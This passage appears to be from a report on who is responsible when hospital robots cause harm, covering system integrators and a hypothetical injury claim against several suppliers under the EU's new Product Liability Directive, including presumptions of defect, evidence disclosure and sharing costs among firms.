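If two robots blocked a patient's bed, the hospital would need records from both makers, the lift and Open-RMF to investigate, but the paper finds no shared procedure for using such data after an incident. Changi requires systems to keep logs of their messages for at least two weeks. That is long enough to explain a late delivery, but the logs might be gone if someone reports an injury a month later.

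### Should the hospital be the integrator?

In a factory cell, one integrator signs off on the whole installation, but a hospital may have nobody in that role. EU machinery law treats several machines as one product if they work as a whole towards the same end, which is hard to say of a medicine robot and a cleaning robot that share a corridor. Open-RMF also divides work that a single company used to do. The library team split it among specialists in building systems, traffic software and robot fleets, which makes it easier to add another maker's robots but harder to tell who checks the combined system.

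The case for making the hospital responsible is that it controls what the suppliers do not. It chooses the robots, writes the evacuation plan and decides where beds may stand. It is also still there years later, when the lift company replaces a controller or a new robot arrives. If it were responsible for the combined system, it would have good reason to demand pause controls and test results before buying.

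The case against making the hospital responsible is that few hospitals employ engineers who can judge traffic software, and makers may refuse to share the code. A hospital could end up accepting responsibility for risks it does not understand. Suppliers might also take less care over how their products work together if the customer were responsible.

Changi General Hospital appoints one integrator for each institution and tests the companies that want the job. Under its *Robotics Middleware For Healthcare (RoMi-H) Empanelment Program 2025* (2025), successful companies receive a two-year certification, with a check after the first year. Each must have an approved lead engineer who signs off its projects. The practical test includes responses to emergencies, but companies that have already deployed Open-RMF are exempt from it. Experience is a reason to shorten the test, but it should still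 cover emergencies because a company may never have faced one in its earlier projects.

Hospitals and integrators can also share the work. ISO 31101, a standard for managing the safety of robot services, allows several organisations to meet its requirements together (ISO, 2023). The integrator is better placed to take responsibility for the combined system, including what each robot does when it loses its network connection. The hospital should be responsible for how it uses the robots. Its contracts should require every supplier to give notice of changes, so that the integrator can repeat the tests before a new lift controller or software version goes into service.

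## A claim against several suppliers under the EU's new liability law

Contracts can settle which supplier tests a hospital's robots, but a visitor injured by a robot is not a party to them. In the EU, the visitor will rely on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if nobody was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December.) A robot placed on the market earlier stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2030.

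The following claim is invented. In March 2027 a hospital in Ghent, Belgium, starts using a delivery robot that opens doors with an arm. A Chinese company made the arm. An American company supplies the AI model that interprets the camera images and directs the arm. A German integrator combined the parts and sells the robot under its own name. In June 2029 the American company sends out an update that the integrator has approved. A week later the arm swings out beside a door and breaks a visitor's elbow. Her treatment, lost income and pain come to €90,000.

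### Whether the robot was defective

The 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new law treats software as a product whether it runs on the robot, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription, so the American company is a manufacturer too. Free open-source software that volunteers supply outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. If a hospital system is based on Open-RMF, the company selling the system would be liable for defects in Open-RMF.

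A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products, safety rules, recalls and any ability to keep learning after sale. A sign telling visitors to stand back would not make a dangerous robot safe. Correcting the software after the accident does not by itself prove that the old version was defective, so the integrator has one less reason to delay a fix.

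The visitor doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the movement. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. In matters of compensation, the EU has placed that risk on the company selling the machine rather than on the person it hits, although Andreas Matthias thought it unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not foresee.

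The preamble also says a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. No court has yet decided whether robots running the same software version count as a series, but if they do, one successful claim could help everyone injured by that version.

### Whom the visitor can sue

| Firm | Why it may be liable | Its most promising defence |
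|---|---|---|
| German integrator | It is the manufacturer of the robot, including the parts it built in | The robot was as safe as the public could expect |
| American AI company | It made a software component that may be defective | The fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions |
| Chinese arm maker | It made a physical component that may be defective | The arm moved exactly as the software commanded |
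| The arm's importer, or its maker's authorised representative in the EU | It stands in for a manufacturer outside the EU | The arm was not defective |

The integrator is the easiest company to sue because the visitor doesn't have to work out which part failed. The American company might answer that its instructions warned against using the model to tell people from doors. If the court agreed, only the integrator would be liable.

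The visitor can sue the American and Chinese companies themselves, but may need a court in each company's home country to collect the money. The Directive therefore makes an importer or authorised representative liable as well. If there is neither, the visitor can claim against a fulfilment service provider, a firm that stores, packs or dispatches the goods. If no liable firm in the EU can be identified, the visitor can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month.

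These substitutes suit a shipped arm better than a downloaded model, because nobody warehouses or dispatches a download. Unless the American company has a representative in the EU or someone counts as the model's importer, the integrator may be the only European firm liable for the model. If the integrator bought the arm directly from China, it may also be the arm's importer, and one German company would then be liable for all three products.

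The hospital does not appear in the table because it only uses the robot. It would count as a manufacturer if it had developed the robot for its own use, which is another drawback of a hospital acting as its own integrator. The visitor can still sue the hospital under Belgian law for carelessness, such as running the robot in a crowded corridor against the instructions.

### Getting hold of the evidence

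The visitor must prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. Almost all the evidence about the defect is on the companies' computers. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile the evidence and present it in a form she can understand. Judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees a document, so a company can't withhold a test report just because it is secret. The European Transport Safety Council had no comparable way to obtain the figures behind Tesla's Dutch approval.

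The Directive requires defendants to disclose evidence but leaves evidence from third parties to national law. The visitor therefore has a good reason to sue the American company as well as the integrator, even if she expects the integrator to pay. If the American company then ignores an order to disclose evidence, the Belgian court doesn't need to enforce the order in California, because it must presume that the product was defective. A British regulator has no such remedy when an engineer in California doesn't cooperate.

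### When the court presumes the answer

Refusing to disclose evidence is one of three grounds for presuming a defect. Another is breaking a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. The third is an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle. The visitor would argue that an arm hitting a bystander is just as obvious a malfunction. The integrator would reply that the arm was opening a door, as designed, when she stepped into its path.

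A fourth presumption is for cases like hers, where the facts are hard to prove. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the visitor faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them despite the disclosure of evidence, and shows that they are likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and she can show that it makes proof difficult without explaining how the model works.

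Suppose her expert estimates a 60% chance that the update made the robot defective. According to the preamble, national law often requires a high degree of probability, which 60% would not meet. But 60% would probably count as likely, although the Directive sets no numerical threshold. The companies can still rebut the presumption, for instance by running the camera recording through the old and new software and showing that both move the arm in the same way.

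If a defect is established and typically causes this kind of injury, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. A model that misclassifies people as doors would typically lead to someone being hit.

### If the logs are missing

The court presumes a defect if the robot lacked a recording function that the law required, or if the integrator has the logs and withholds them. But if the integrator lawfully deleted the logs before the visitor sued, it has nothing to disclose, and she must rely on the presumption for difficult cases.

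An injured visitor has three years to sue, but the EU's machinery rules require the robot to keep data on safety-related decisions for only one year. If she waits eighteen months to see whether her elbow heals, the most useful evidence could easily be gone. She should ask for the data immediately, and the integrator should keep it after any accident, since the data might also show that its product was not at fault.

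### Last week's update, and other changes

Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The integrator sold this robot in 2027 and the update came in 2029, so the integrator could probably have used this defence. The new Directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software, a digital service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The integrator approved the update, so the update was within its control. A patch that the hospital found online and installed without the integrator's consent would normally be outside the integrator's control.

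A substantially modified robot is legally a new product. Anyone who makes such a modification outside the manufacturer's control and then puts the robot into service takes on a manufacturer's liability, except for damage from a part the change didn't affect. The Directive uses product safety law's test for what counts as substantial, where that law has one, so a hospital that only raised the arm's speed might escape this liability, as the factory might with its robot cell. The visitor's claim against the hospital would then depend on ordinary negligence law.

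Claims against a manufacturer normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market or into service, here in March 2037, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. An update, or a system's continued learning, can be a substantial modification, which restarts the ten years. A substantial modification in June 2029 would move the limit to June 2039. Within that limit, the visitor has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable.

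The companies have two other defences, but both are narrow. Complying with the law protects them only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect, so a CE mark is not enough. They can also argue that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Engineers have long known that learned software can misread unfamiliar scenes, and a company would struggle to show that nobody could have found this error by testing the update. But a manufacturer might succeed if the failure were of an entirely new kind.

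### If one firm cannot pay

The liable firms are jointly and severally liable, so the visitor can collect the full €90,000 from any of them. Suppose the court finds that the model misread the scene and the arm's brake was too slow. It sets the shares at 50% for the integrator, 40% for the American company and 10% for the arm maker. The integrator could pay the €90,000 and then try to recover €36,000 from the American company in California and €9,000 from the arm maker in China.

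If the American company is insolvent, the visitor loses nothing, but the integrator may have to cover the €36,000. If the integrator is insolvent, she can claim the full amount from either of the others, even the arm maker, whose share is 10%. She may then have to collect it abroad, especially if the integrator was also the arm's importer and no other firm in the EU is liable in the suppliers' place.

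The Directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. Member states can choose whether to set up a fund for people who cannot collect compensation from anyone. An injured cyclist in Britain is better protected against going unpaid, because the claim goes first to the car's insurer.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Each member state has to put the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

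Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Belgium's government approved a preliminary draft on 18 July. Maistriaux, Vandenbussche and Hambückers wrote in August that the draft still needed an opinion from the Council of State and a vote in parliament, but they saw no sign that Belgium would miss the deadline (*Belgium moves to transpose new Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

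A delay would matter to the visitor because a private person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. Until Belgium changed its law, she would have to rely on its existing rules, which already make producers liable without fault. She could probably claim against the robot's maker, but without the new presumptions. Belgian judges would have to interpret the old rules in line with the Directive as far as the wording allowed.

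National laws will differ slightly even where countries pass them on time. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not let companies argue in their defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps that defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a test that is easier for claimants to meet than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter national rules.

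### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed two liability laws on 28 September 2022 (Wery, 2022, *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l’IA*). One became the Product Liability Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, covered fault-based claims and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a person's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal and formally did so that October, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*.

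In the Ghent case, the withdrawn proposal would mainly have helped the visitor in a claim against the hospital. If staff had ignored the instructions for supervising the robot, the visitor could have asked the court to presume that this caused the arm to move. The proposal would also have helped people whose losses are not product damage, such as a job applicant whom a program rejected because of her origin.

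*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. Kokalari's argument is weak for injured people because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not provide compensation. A better argument against reviving the 2022 liability proposal is that the Product Liability Directive now covers most physical injuries from AI products, leaving a smaller gap in the law than in 2022.

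### Do the presumptions go too far?

The argument for the presumptions is that without them, the visitor would have to pay an expert to reconstruct a model that only its developer can inspect, which might cost nearly as much as the €90,000 she is claiming. BEUC's *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products* describes the revised law as a success for consumers. Insurers will also benefit, because a health insurer that has paid for her treatment can take over that part of the claim.

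Business groups object to the law's cost and the risk of unfairness. *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), argues that the disclosure rules threaten procedural fairness. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's states, pointed to the burden on manufacturers, especially component makers. Januschewsky, a solo software developer, thinks the Directive matters more to small software firms than the AI Act does.

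Part of the objection is arithmetical. If a defect is 60% likely, and a defect would have a 60% chance of being the cause, the chance that a defect caused the injury is only 36%. A court that presumed both the defect and the causal link could therefore hold a company liable for an accident its product probably did not cause. In practice the two are usually more closely linked, because evidence that the arm moved wrongly is also evidence of why the elbow broke. Judges can avoid the problem by asking whether it is likely that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

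Great Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the old directive, has no such presumptions and does not clearly cover downloaded software. But a claimant in Liverpool needs to show only that her account is more likely than not, and English courts already order extensive disclosure, so her 60% might be enough without any presumption. The new rules should apply in Belfast, because Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The presumptions will make the most difference in countries that used to demand near-certainty and gave claimants little access to documents.

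### Who pays in the end

No contract can limit what a liable company owes the visitor, but the companies can largely decide among themselves who bears the cost. If the American company's standard terms cap its liability to the integrator at one year's fee, €20,000, the integrator recovers that amount instead of €36,000, and its own cost rises from €45,000 to €61,000. The cap would not apply if the visitor sued the American company directly, so a well-advised supplier would also demand an indemnity, a promise that the integrator will refund what the supplier has to pay her.

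The Directive therefore determines which companies must pay the claimant, but the final cost may fall on whichever company has less bargaining power. If the integrator has agreed to indemnify the company best placed to fix the model, that company has less incentive to fix it. It still has some incentive, because the indemnity is worthless if the integrator goes bankrupt.

A software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it sold its component can agree with the integrator that the integrator won't try to recover from it the compensation paid to the visitor. The visitor can still sue the supplier. The rule doesn't cover small firms that make grippers or brakes, and a software supplier with many competitors may not get the integrator to agree.

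Insurance can make the cost bearable. If 1,000 robots caused one €90,000 injury a year, the expected cost would be €90 per robot a year, before the insurer's expenses. An uninsured company with ten employees could fail after a single claim. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, data loss and psychological injury, and to agree in their contracts who supplies safety updates and who must hand over information after a claim. For the German integrator, access to the American company's test records may be worth more than a higher liability cap, because without those records it may be unable to rebut a presumption about software it did not write.
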